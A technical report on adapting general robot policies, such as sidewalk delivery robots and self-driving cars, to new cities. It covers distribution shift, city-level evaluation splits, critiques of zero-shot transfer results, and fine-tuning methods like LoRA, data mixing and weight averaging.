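# Calibrating general robot policies to local environments

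## General robot policies and what it means to calibrate them to a place

A robot policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Developers increasingly train one policy on data from many cities, buildings or machines, then deploy it in places that contributed little or no data. Local calibration is any adjustment that fits such a policy, or the system around it, to one place. It matters most for robots that share space with the public, such as self-driving cars and delivery robots, because streets differ from town to town and a mistake can hurt someone.

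### How a robot acquires a policy

*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the wheeled robots that Coco Robotics uses to deliver food along city pavements. The policy takes in about three seconds of camera images, the robot's recent positions and speeds, and the distance and direction of the next point on its route. It outputs a sequence of waypoints, each a position and a heading, for up to the next eight seconds. These inputs are the observation o and the waypoints are the action a, so π(a | o) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a after observation o.

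One way to get such a function is to copy people, which is called imitation learning. He and colleagues had about 50 hours of recordings from several US cities in which human operators steered the robots. Training changes the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the action the operator took becomes more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log π(a | o) over the recordings. A well-known weakness of this method is that the recordings contain few examples of getting back on course, because operators seldom drift off it. A robot that makes a small error ends up somewhere slightly unlike its training data, makes a larger error there, and so on. To add the missing examples, He and colleagues rebuilt each scene in three dimensions from the video, bent the robot's path away from the true one, and paired the altered camera views with a path back.

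A good score against recordings can mislead because errors compound once a policy is acting. An open-loop test compares the actions a policy proposes with the recorded ones, while in a closed-loop test the policy's actions change what it encounters next. He and colleagues ran both tests on their own policy and on CityWalker, an earlier navigation policy that they retrained on the same data. Against the recordings, the two were nearly equal, with errors in predicted position after one second of 0.342 for the new policy and 0.353 for CityWalker, though a measure that credits the best of several proposed paths separated them more. On real pavements, the new policy avoided a crossing pedestrian in 76% of trials and CityWalker in 29%. The test used only four routes, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to luck.

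The alternative to copying is trial and reward, or reinforcement learning. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a rule scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more probable. The rule can be very short. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, gave a simulated car one point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. A policy trained this way gets plenty of experience of its own mistakes, which recordings lack. *UrbanVerse* (2025) describes a policy that learned in simulated streets and then drove a Coco robot 337 metres through real ones, with two human interventions and no collisions. Engineers call this zero-shot transfer, which means using a policy in a target place, where the robot is to work, without adjusting it to that place. The source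 place is wherever the training data came from, in this case a simulator.

### Why developers pool data

A robot that never leaves one building needs data only from that building. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), this is why most commercial robots stay in factories and warehouses. Nobody can record every home and street in advance, so developers pool data in the hope that variety can replace local data.

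The best support for that hope comes from the accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025). The researchers trained versions of a household robot policy on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples equal so that only the variety changed. They then tested each version in mock homes absent from the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as a control policy trained partly on data from the test homes. This suggests that a policy trained in enough places would not need local calibration, but the result is an average over four tidying jobs in rooms without crowds or traffic law, and even there unfamiliar drawer handles remained a persistent difficulty.

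Pooling produces a general policy. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe one with about five billion parameters that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Its training data include demonstrations on many robots, failed attempts, videos of people doing chores, and material from the web. In November, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model of the same type in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Coco Robotics (2026), whose robots travel on pavements, credits data from flooded streets in Miami, snow in Chicago and dense traffic in Los Angeles for its latest robots, though this is the company's own account.

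Pooling robot data can help or hurt a policy. In *π0.5*, removing the data from other types of robot made the policy clearly worse. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), by contrast, ordinary training on five pooled robot sources cut average success on real robots by 10.8 percentage points compared with training on each source separately. How developers mix the data probably accounts for much of the difference. Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on varied examples averages incompatible strategies, and they label each example with its speed and quality to keep the strategies separate.

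A middle course is to train a general policy and then specialise it. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) compared one policy for 12 humanoid robots with a specialist policy for each. The general policy earned about 85% of the specialists' reward. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, it earned about 10% more than the specialists. The study varied the robots' bodies rather than their locations, so it only suggests that the same approach could help a robot moved to a new town.

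### Four ways in which a place can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it meets in use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact by writing a single step of a robot's activity as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

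Here s is the state of the world, o the sensor output, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift has occurred when the whole product differs between training and use, which requires at least one factor to have changed. The factor p(a | s, o) covers the robot's own hardware and software, which normally move with the robot, while the other factors can change with the place.

For a robot on a street, a more practical division has four kinds of shift. The street's appearance shifts when a robot used to pale concrete in sunshine meets wet black cobbles at dusk. Its layout and rules shift when traffic drives on the other side of the road. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a policy from Singapore, where cars drive on the left, kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on within four seconds. Physical dynamics shift when a braking command that stopped the robot promptly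 on dry asphalt lets it slide on a wet slope. People's responses shift when pedestrians who used to step aside keep walking.

People's responses and slippery slopes are both part of p(s′ | s, a) in the formula, but there are good reasons to separate them. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026), which studies this interaction shift, points out that a policy trained with crowds that never made way for it is needlessly slow among people who do, while one trained with crowds that always made way may collide with people who don't.

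*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by keeping the simulated streets and three navigation programs fixed and changing only how hurried the pedestrians were. This reversed which program did better in 8.6% of comparisons by the robot's travel time and 22.4% of comparisons by average delay to pedestrians. A language model supplied the pedestrians' habits, so these figures show how much a ranking can depend on the crowd but are weak evidence about any real crowd. Unlike a wet slope, people also respond to robots. *TRACER* (2026) stresses that they adapt to how robots move, and that the robots then adapt to them.

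Robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed published results for policies trained on highways in CARLA, a driving simulator. The SRM method lost about 3% of its score under mild changes in weather and light, but about 86% on new road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. SVEA gained about 8% in the mild weather and lost about 96% on the new layouts. These percentages are approximate because the researchers read the starting scores off published graphs. Their formula covers both kinds of change with a single factor, p(s), but these results are a reason to consider appearance and layout separately.

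Sensor data alone may not reveal a shift. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left seven times in ten, with a camera that shows the true side. Later, the robot starts on the left three times in ten, but the camera now mirrors the image. The camera therefore shows "left" seven times in ten in both periods, and the change can be detected only once the robot moves.

### One score for each place

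Wang and colleagues treat a city as a distribution over situations: draw a piece of the city's map, then draw starting positions and goals for the traffic on it. The same idea gives a score for any policy in any place. Let C be the place, ξ a situation, and u the outcome, say 1 for a delivery without incident and 0 otherwise. Then

J(π, C) = Σ P(ξ | C) · E[u | π, ξ]

with the sum running over situations. J(policy, place) is therefore the average outcome over the situations that the place produces, each counted as often as the place produces it. Estimating it takes a closed-loop test, since the outcome depends on where the policy's own actions lead. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy, for example, reached its goal in 42% of simulated Singapore scenarios under zero-shot transfer. Local calibration succeeds if it raises J for the target place.

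A developer usually first sees a policy's average score over all the training places, w₁J(π, C₁) + … + wₖJ(π, Cₖ), where the weights are the places' shares of the data and add up to one. If there are twenty places with equal shares, a policy that succeeds 97% of the time in nineteen of them and 40% of the time in the twentieth still averages just over 94%. A place with a smaller share affects the average even less. If an old town supplies 1% of the data, lifting its score from 40% to 90% raises the average by half a percentage point, the same as a gain of about half a point everywhere else. Training towards the average therefore puts little weight on success in the old town, and none on success in places outside the training pool.

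Real data pools are unbalanced in this way. *OXE-AugE* (2025) describes a severe imbalance among the robot types in OXE, a large shared collection of robot data, and notes that policies typically do much better on the robots that are well represented. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general policies on simulated tabletop tasks, and all four performed worse when conditions differed from those in training. One policy's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3%, and the size of the losses varied a good deal from task to task.

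An average can also mislead within a single place, where good results on quiet mornings can hide bad ones on a market day. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated test of pavement navigation, the amount of pavement training data mattered most to performance, and the best policy still failed an average of 0.68 times per 100 metres. Nearly all the policies struggled with complex pedestrian behaviour, so the failure rate on a crowded street could well be higher than that average.

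### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers also use "calibration" to mean confidence calibration, which makes a system's stated probabilities or error bounds match how often it is right. If a robot assigns a 90% probability to "this pedestrian will stop" on a hundred occasions, the pedestrian should stop on about ninety of them. A robot that expects to fail on six deliveries in ten, and does, has excellent confidence calibration but a poor J. A robot that copes well with the old town may still be far too confident in its forecasts there. The two kinds of calibration overlap, because correcting a robot's confidence for a new site is one form of local calibration. The rest of this report therefore always specifies which kind it means.

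### Where engineers can intervene

King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, reports that Starship Technologies, which offered robot deliveries at more than 60 campuses, is redeploying its 1,200 robots to cities. Imagine one of them leaving a campus of wide paths and obliging students for a dense old town. Its engineers have six places to intervene:

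- They can change the policy's weights by fine-tuning it on recordings from the old town.
- They can build the town's streets in a simulator and train the policy there before the robot meets any residents.
- They can adjust its response to people, so that it waits for a hurried shopper where it would have counted on a student to step aside.
- They can widen the error bounds around its forecasts until the town's pedestrians stay inside them as often as the system states.
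- They can leave the network alone and change its inputs and rules, for instance with a new map of kerbs and steps or a ban on entering the tram lane.
- They can narrow its operating scope, meaning the roads, areas, hours, speeds and weather in which it may work (engineers call this the operational design domain), perhaps to the wider streets before ten in the morning.

Companies combine these. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally*, reports that Coco's robots spend about a week mapping the pavements, ramps and obstacles of a new city, can practise in a digital replica of it, and use roads and bike lanes only where the law allows. The categories also overlap. Santjoko and colleagues keep a cautious base policy frozen and add a small set of weights trained among people who make way. The influence of these added weights depends on the crowd around the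 robot. Ai and colleagues can change how their policy does a task by changing its written instructions and example images, without altering its weights.

Unlike the other approaches, narrowing the operating scope changes C and leaves the policy π unchanged. J is then averaged over fewer and easier situations, so the score can rise from 40% to 95% even though the robot is no better at crossing the market square.

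## How places differ and what an unadjusted policy loses

How much performance a policy loses in a new place depends on how that place differs from its training data and on how varied that data was. For pavements, researchers have so far measured the streets themselves more than how robots perform on them. For roads, several groups have measured the losses directly by training a model in one city and testing it in another.

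### Differences between pavements

In *The Robotability Score*, Franchi, Parreira and colleagues (2025) set out to rate how well any stretch of pavement suits a wheeled robot. They interviewed ten specialists in fields such as robotics, accessibility and urban planning, chose 24 features, and surveyed 47 experts. Each expert saw 50 random pairs of features, such as pavement width and shade, and from each pair picked the one they thought mattered more for robot navigation.

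To turn these choices into weights, the researchers filled in a table M, where

Mᵢⱼ = (times experts chose feature i over j) / (times they chose j over i)

If eight experts choose width over shade and two choose shade over width, the entry for width over shade is 4 and the mirror entry is 1/4. Suppose the experts were perfectly consistent, so that every entry equalled the ratio of two underlying weights, wᵢ/wⱼ. Multiplying the table by the list of weights would then give back the same list, scaled up by the number of features. A list with this property is an eigenvector of the table. Real answers are never that consistent, so Franchi and colleagues took the eigenvector with the largest scaling factor and shrank it until the weights added up to one. The score at a point on the pavement is then

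R = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the local value of feature i on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is +1 if the feature helps a robot and −1 if it hinders one.

The experts gave pedestrian activity more weight than the pavement's physical features. Pedestrian density has the largest weight (0.111), followed by people's reasons for being on the street, such as commuting or shopping (0.084), and pedestrian flow (0.081). Surface condition has 0.066, pavement width 0.062, street furniture 0.059, kerb ramps 0.048 and slope 0.029. These weights are opinions, and the experts often disagreed. For about 30% of the possible trios of features, their pooled preferences were circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Industry roboticists gave pedestrian flow a weight of 0.023 and academic roboticists gave it 0.072, but only about eight respondents were from industry.

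Franchi and colleagues then scored 1.9 million points in New York City, roughly 15 metres apart. They could estimate 19 of the 24 features, though for three of those they had to assume one value for the whole city. They counted pedestrians, vehicles and cyclists in 7.6 million dashcam images from August 2023. The best area scored 3.0 times as high as the worst, but that ratio depends on how the features were scaled before they were added and subtracted to give R, so it doesn't show how much less often a robot would fail in the best area.

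As a check, two operators took turns steering a wheeled rubbish bin by joystick through four neighbourhoods in the late afternoon. In Elmhurst, a high-scoring part of Queens, they met only two groups of people on a trip round a whole block, and the main trouble was broken pavement. In Jackson Heights, the low-scoring neighbourhood next door, they struggled with crowds, narrow pavements and food stalls. At Herald Square in Manhattan, also low-scoring, pedestrians surrounded the robot and the operators lost sight of it several times. The trial covered only four sites and people steered the robot, so it is better evidence about the streets than about any policy. It does show that the "place" in local calibration can be much smaller than a city, since a robot that works well in Elmhurst may not be ready for Jackson Heights.

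A low score means that a street is difficult, but not necessarily that it is unfamiliar to the policy. Herald Square is hard for every robot, but a policy trained there would at least have its crowds in the training data. That policy could still make mistakes in an easy suburb if, say, the pavements end without warning. A test of what a policy loses by being new to a place has to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, and several of the driving studies do so only in part.

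### Differences between roads

Roads differ in which side traffic drives on, the shape of junctions, the signs, the density of traffic and what vehicles typically do. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted three large collections of recorded traffic, nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, to one format. Straight-line driving made up 54% to 68% of the recorded movements, depending on the collection, and Waymo's had about twice as many turns as the other two.

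Feng and colleagues used these recordings to study trajectory prediction, in which a model uses two seconds of traffic data to forecast where a vehicle will go in the next six. Many driving systems plan around such forecasts, though a forecast is not itself a policy. The error score is the distance in metres between the vehicle's true final position and the closest of six forecasts, plus a penalty of up to one point if the model gave that forecast a low probability. A model called MTR, trained on nuScenes, scored 2.86 on other nuScenes recordings and 7.38 on Waymo's. When trained on Waymo's data instead, it scored 2.13 on Waymo's recordings.

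Pooling all three collections lowered MTR's error on nuScenes to 2.27, and the gain was mostly in the rarer manoeuvres. The error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight driving. Variety seems to matter as well as volume, because when Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model, AutoBot, on 30,000 samples from each collection in turn, the Waymo version still had the lowest average error across all three.

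These collections were recorded and labelled differently, so part of the loss may have nothing to do with place. To reduce that problem, Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in a single collection, nuPlan. The errors were as follows.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
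| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The locally trained model did best in every city. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to left-hand traffic. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where cars keep right as they do in Boston, than in Singapore. The losses also aren't symmetrical, since the Pittsburgh model did fairly well in Boston.

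### Why tests must keep cities apart

Many published driving scores don't reflect losses of this kind because the training and test recordings come from the same cities, and often the same streets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the overlap in two datasets used for online mapping, the task of drawing the surrounding lanes and kerbs from live sensor data. The makers of both datasets had separated training from test recordings by time. In nuScenes, about 80% of validation samples and 85% of test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were about 45% and 42%.

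When a model is tested in places it saw during training, it can do well by recognising the spot and recalling its map. Lilja and colleagues show one model correctly drawing a side road that no camera could see. When they divided nuScenes so that training and test data came from different neighbourhoods, the best camera-based method's accuracy score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2, which covers more ground, the same method's score fell from 65.3 to 55.2. Adding nuScenes training frames at closer intervals raised the score by up to 24.9 points under the original split but by at most 0.7 under the new one, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from better recall of familiar streets.

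Separating whole districts or cities lowered the score on nuScenes further, to an average of 21.4. Most of the drop had therefore already happened between neighbourhoods. The comparison is rough because the test areas weren't identical, but it suggests that moving to a new city isn't the only change in location that matters.

A test that uses the same cities as training would overstate transfer even if the two shared no streets. Training would still have covered the target city's traffic rules, road markings and typical junctions, so the test would estimate the policy's average J over the training cities. To measure the score in an unfamiliar city, developers need a city-level split, which keeps every recording from that city out of training.

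Some parts of a driving system may also suffer more than others. *CityGen* (2026) compares a baseline apparently trained on all the cities in its benchmark with one trained only on the source city. The overlap between predicted and true road layouts was 76% for the first and 43% for the second, while the average error in the planned path rose only from 0.87 to 1.05 metres. A planner can often work with a poor map for a few seconds, especially on a straight road.

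### From Boston to Singapore

The most detailed public study of city-level splits for driving policies is *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026). They tested whether a policy transfers better between cities if its image encoder, the part of the network that condenses camera images into features, is trained without human labels. Their baseline encoders were trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The alternatives used three self-supervised methods. MAE hides parts of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels, I-JEPA predicts a condensed description of the hidden parts, and DINOv2 learns to give matching descriptions to different views of one image. The researchers tried versions of each trained on ImageNet and versions trained on nuScenes driving footage.

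For the open-loop test, the researchers attached each encoder to a planner called LAW and trained it on a small set of nuScenes recordings from either Boston (2.1 hours) or Singapore (1.7 hours). The planner then proposed three-second paths in both cities. They measured how far these paths were, on average, from the path the human driver took and how often they would have hit something.

With the baseline encoder, a Swin Transformer, the Boston policy's average error rose from 0.60 metres in Boston to 5.86 in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. Naeinian and colleagues summarise such changes with a ratio:

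error ratio = error of the Boston policy in Singapore / error of the same policy in Boston

A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost. The baseline's ratios were 9.77 for distance and 19.34 for collisions (the abstract has 19.43, probably a slip). With an I-JEPA encoder pretrained on nuScenes, the ratios were 1.20 and 0.75.

The published ratio divides by the policy's error in its home city, so it combines the loss from unfamiliarity with any difference in difficulty between the two cities. A comparison with a policy trained in the target city is fairer. The baseline trained and tested in Singapore had an error of 0.87 metres, and the Boston policy's error there was 6.7 times as large. The Singapore policy's error in Boston was 1.85 times the Boston policy's, compared with a published ratio of 1.28. Transfer to Singapore was still much worse than transfer to Boston, but by a smaller margin than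 the published ratios imply.

The ratio also makes a policy look better if it performs badly in the city where it was trained. One DINOv2 policy trained on Singapore has a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03 because its error was almost as high in Singapore (3.69 metres) as in Boston (3.80 metres). Similarly, the I-JEPA policy's collision ratio of 0.75 is partly due to its collision rate of 0.65% in Boston, which was twice the baseline's.

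Its results in Singapore are still good in absolute terms. The error was 0.95 metres and the collision rate was 0.49%, close to the 0.87 metres and 0.58% of the baseline trained in Singapore. If this held up, a better encoder would remove most of the need for local driving data in this test.

There are several reasons to doubt that it would. Naeinian and colleagues tested 12 policies with encoders pretrained on nuScenes, and ten of them still had errors of at least 3.5 metres when trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. Two of the ten used the same I-JEPA method as the successful encoder, but on square images instead of wide ones. The successful encoder also did badly in Singapore when the planner was trained there, with an error of 2.50 metres. That is worse than after training in Boston, which makes little sense unless the training is unstable. The supplement also gives different errors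 for this encoder when it was trained and tested in the same city, with 1.38 metres in Boston and 4.52 in Singapore, compared with 0.79 and 2.50 in the main table. Each result comes from a single training run, so there is no measure of how much luck contributed.

It is also unclear whether this result is strictly "zero-shot". The nuScenes footage covers both cities, and Naeinian and colleagues do not report removing the target city before pretraining the encoder. The encoder had therefore probably seen Singapore's streets, though without any example of how to drive on them. If so, the result is evidence for local calibration with unlabelled video, and weaker evidence about policies deployed with no local data.

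In June, *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* appeared with a revised abstract that makes more cautious claims. It omits all four ratios, reports large reductions for only "some" of the self-supervised methods pretrained on driving data, and no longer singles out the change from right-hand to left-hand traffic.

### The same question in simulation

Naeinian and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores the planned path in a short simulation. The score is

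PDMS = NC × DAC × [5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C] / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time gap and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a collision or a trip off the road can wipe out the whole score. With TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and laser scans, and a conventional supervised encoder, the scores in per cent were as follows.

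| Training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

Policies trained on a single city's data did not always do best in that city. The Boston policy fell from 73.3 at home to 41.5 in Singapore, but this may not be a failure of transfer, since the policy trained in Singapore scored only 41.0 there, slightly below all three policies trained in other cities. Pittsburgh's own policy also did slightly worse at home than the ones from Boston and Las Vegas. The most likely reason is a shortage of data, since the training set has 73 hours from Las Vegas but under ten from Pittsburgh and under six from Singapore. In both Pittsburgh and Singapore, only the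 policy trained on all four cities did much better. For developers, this is an argument for adding local data to a broad pool rather than training on local data alone.

Self-supervised encoders helped less here than in the best open-loop result. With TransFuser, the gains were modest and uneven. In a camera-only version of the planner, an MAE encoder pretrained on nuScenes raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by more than four points after training in Boston, Pittsburgh or Las Vegas, and by about three points after training in Singapore.

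NAVSIM is not a full closed-loop test, although Naeinian and colleagues describe this evaluation as closed-loop. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, explain that in the original version the policy sees one set of images and commits to a four-second path, while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The second version makes the traffic react and tests the policy again from nearby viewpoints rendered in advance, but it still tracks the effects of the policy's mistakes only briefly.

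Löwens and colleagues also showed that NAVSIM scores depend little on current traffic. They replaced a planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, along with the car's current motion and route command. It scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM, against 93.7 with working cameras. On Bench2Drive, a fully closed-loop simulated test, the planner completed 9.5% of routes with the stored features and 30.5% with cameras. A policy could therefore transfer well on NAVSIM and still cope badly with a new city's drivers or with pedestrians who step out sooner. Wang and colleagues' Boston policy, which reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios, did have to deal with the consequences of its own driving.

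### Policies that have seen several cities

A general policy should lose less performance in a new place than one trained in a single city, and some evidence suggests it does. Löwens and colleagues retrained their camera-based planner on the roughly 80% of the training set that did not come from Pittsburgh, then tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes from the newer NAVSIM. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they held out two simulated towns from Bench2Drive in the same way, the share of completed routes rose from 24.1% to 27.7%.

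It would be odd if removing local data helped, so the small gains may be noise. But there is no sign of the collapse that Naeinian and colleagues found with their baseline. The two results are compatible because training data from three other cities covers a wider range of junctions and traffic than two hours of data from Boston. The large losses in online mapping also fit, because a mapping model has to reproduce the exact local layout and so benefits much more from memorizing it than a planner, which only has to find a safe path.

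Still, Pittsburgh is a fairly easy test of an unfamiliar city, since traffic keeps right there, as it does in Boston and Las Vegas. Leaving out Singapore, where traffic keeps left, would have been a harder test. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have not yet properly explored how planners trained on large datasets such as nuPlan handle new street layouts in closed loop, or how they recover after straying from their intended path. Their benchmark is meant to test both.

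### Developers' zero-shot demonstrations

Companies have much larger and more varied datasets than these, and their public demonstrations are far more encouraging. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), from the British developer Wayve, describes driving in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days with a single model, without retraining it for any region or giving it detailed maps. Safety supervisors oversaw more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The cars drove through Alpine hairpins, storms in Montana and the backstreets of Yokohama. Wayve aimed to reach 500 cities by the end of 2025 and later reported that total. Nuro, a Californian developer, has given a similar zero-shot demonstration in Tokyo, where cars drive on the left.

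These drives are good evidence that a broadly trained policy can function in an unfamiliar city without local calibration. They contrast sharply with the Boston baseline, which had errors of 5.86 metres. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Wayve's fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so its model had learned from traffic on both sides of the road before the tour began.

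Wayve's "new" cities also differ in how much earlier data the company had. Of the 90 cities, 62% were new to its test fleet. Wayve had sparse data from carmakers or other partners for 47% of the 90, and no earlier data for only 14%, or about 13 cities. Only these cities strictly test driving without local data, and there are no separate results for them.

More importantly, Wayve gives no measure of how well the model drove, such as how often supervisors intervened, in which cities, and why. Without intervention rates, outsiders can't tell whether the model did as well in the 13 cities as in London or needed human intervention ten times as often. The routes matter too, because one neighborhood can't stand in for another, as with Elmhurst and Jackson Heights. Spread evenly, 10,000 hours would come to about 110 hours per city, enough to meet plenty of ordinary traffic but few rare hazards.

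A supervised drive is also an easier test than a driverless one. If the car misreads an unfamiliar junction and the supervisor brakes in time, the tour can continue and the city still counts towards the total. Without a supervisor, the same mistake could cause a crash.

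## Further training on local data

When a general policy does badly in a new town, the most direct remedy is to train it further on data from that town. Fine-tuning starts from the general policy's weights instead of random ones, so the policy should keep most of what it learned about kerbs, cars and people, and need far less data than the original training did. But it may memorise a few local streets and lose skills it will need later, perhaps on those same streets.

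### The steps of fine-tuning

When a delivery robot moves from a campus to an old town, its engineers first collect demonstrations, usually by having operators steer it around the town. Self-driving companies do the same with cars. Waymo says that drivers from the Tokyo taxi company Nihon Kotsu have operated its vehicles on wide arterial roads and narrow local streets to collect data for adapting its system to the city. Developers can also target a single local hazard, as Waymo did when it gathered data from Austin's school buses.

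Small datasets tend to contain accidental patterns. Skrodelis (2026), in *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, mentions a driving policy that learned to brake for an indicator light instead of pedestrians. (Vision-language-action models are policies of the same type as π0.5 and π0.7.) If it happened to rain whenever the operators crossed the tram lane, the delivery robot might learn to slow down for wet ground and ignore the trams. Recording the crossing on five different days would probably help more than recording it fifty times in one afternoon.

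The engineers then choose which weights may change. Full fine-tuning lets all of them change, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of weights and leaves the network free to memorise. They can also freeze part of the network, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a layer whose weights form a table W, LoRA leaves W alone and trains a correction, so that the layer computes with

W + AB

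W is a d × k matrix, A is d × r, and B is r × k, where r is a small number called the rank. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. Either A or B starts as all zeros, so AB is zero at first and training starts from exactly the general policy.

The correction AB can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, which limits what the policy can learn and how much it can unlearn. An adapter is also small enough for a company to keep one for each town and load it on top of a shared general policy. *Towards Accessible Physical AI* (Omaisan and Mohamed, 2025) uses LoRA to fit large policies to cheap robots. RCRA, a method for robots that move among pedestrians, also uses LoRA.

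After training, the engineers select a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The last checkpoint is often not the best. The loss on the training recordings is a poor guide, because it keeps falling while the policy memorises them. A better method is to test several checkpoints on streets and days that the recordings don't cover, and then to test the best one again somewhere else, because the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. If 87 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50% and each got ten trials, there would be about a 61% chance of at least one succeeding nine or ten times.

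### How often the policy sees each local hour

Training on local data alone would let the policy drift a long way from its general skills, so developers often mix the two kinds of data. The loss is then

L = (1 − a) · L_general + a · L_local

where L_general and L_local are the average losses on the general and local recordings. Here a is the local share of the training examples, from 0 to 1, and has nothing to do with the action a in earlier formulas.

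Suppose the engineers have 10,000 hours of general data and 500 hours from the old town. If they pooled everything, local data would make up just under 5% of the training. They set a to 0.3 instead. Each local hour now gets 0.3/500 = 0.0006 of the training and each general hour gets 0.7/10,000 = 0.00007, so the policy trains on each local hour about 8.6 times as often as a general one. Over 10,000 hours' worth of examples, it trains on the local recordings six times and on the equivalent of 70% of the general ones.

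With only 50 local hours and the same share, the run would go through them 60 times. By then the policy can lower its loss by memorizing that the operator swerved left at a certain blue door to avoid some bins, which doesn't help once the bins have been moved. This is overfitting, where the policy gets better on its training recordings but stays the same or gets worse in new situations in the same town.

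Forgetting has a different cause. If a is 1, the loss does not penalize changes that ruin skills missing from the local recordings. This matters even if the robot will never go back to the campus, because 500 hours in the old town may include no snow, no ambulance and no child chasing a ball. The robot will eventually meet them there, and its ability to handle them comes from the general data. Forgetting can therefore lower J for the old town even though the policy's score on ordinary local days has gone up.

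Raising *a* makes both problems worse, while lowering it slows local learning. There is no formula for the right value. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes mixing as the most common effective remedy for forgetting, but notes that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and real-world tests.

### Overfitting to a few demonstrations

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both problems on robot arms. In simulation, they took a policy trained on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of a new one. The longer they trained it, the worse it did on its old tasks. Eventually it could get worse at the new task too, even with the objects laid out as in the demonstrations. Carefully tuning the learning rate and the length of training did not fix this.

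They then fine-tuned a policy for a real arm on about 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, and separately on about 100 of putting dishes in a rack. All the demonstrations for a task came from one setting. Existing methods generally reached 70–80% success in that setting, but averaged only 30–50% when the researchers changed things like the background, the objects or the camera angle. The methods included full fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing the language part of the network, and mixing in general data, and none of them prevented the drop. Similarly, a delivery robot's policy might do well on the three streets where operators recorded demonstrations but struggle on nearby ones.

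Yadav and colleagues' own remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_general + α · θ_tuned

An α of 0 gives the general policy and an α of 1 gives the fully tuned one. For the real arm, the researchers tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, picked the value that did best in one changed scene, and used it in two others. The success rate in those two scenes was over 60% for the dishes and close to 80% for the whiteboard. Across 44 other real-world tasks, the averaged policy did about as well as the original.

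Averaging worked best when the researchers had also mixed general data into the fine-tuning. Mixing alone almost always protected the old skills, but it didn't reliably help the new skill work when the scene changed. A developer who relies on mixing alone may therefore prevent forgetting but still end up with an overfitted policy.

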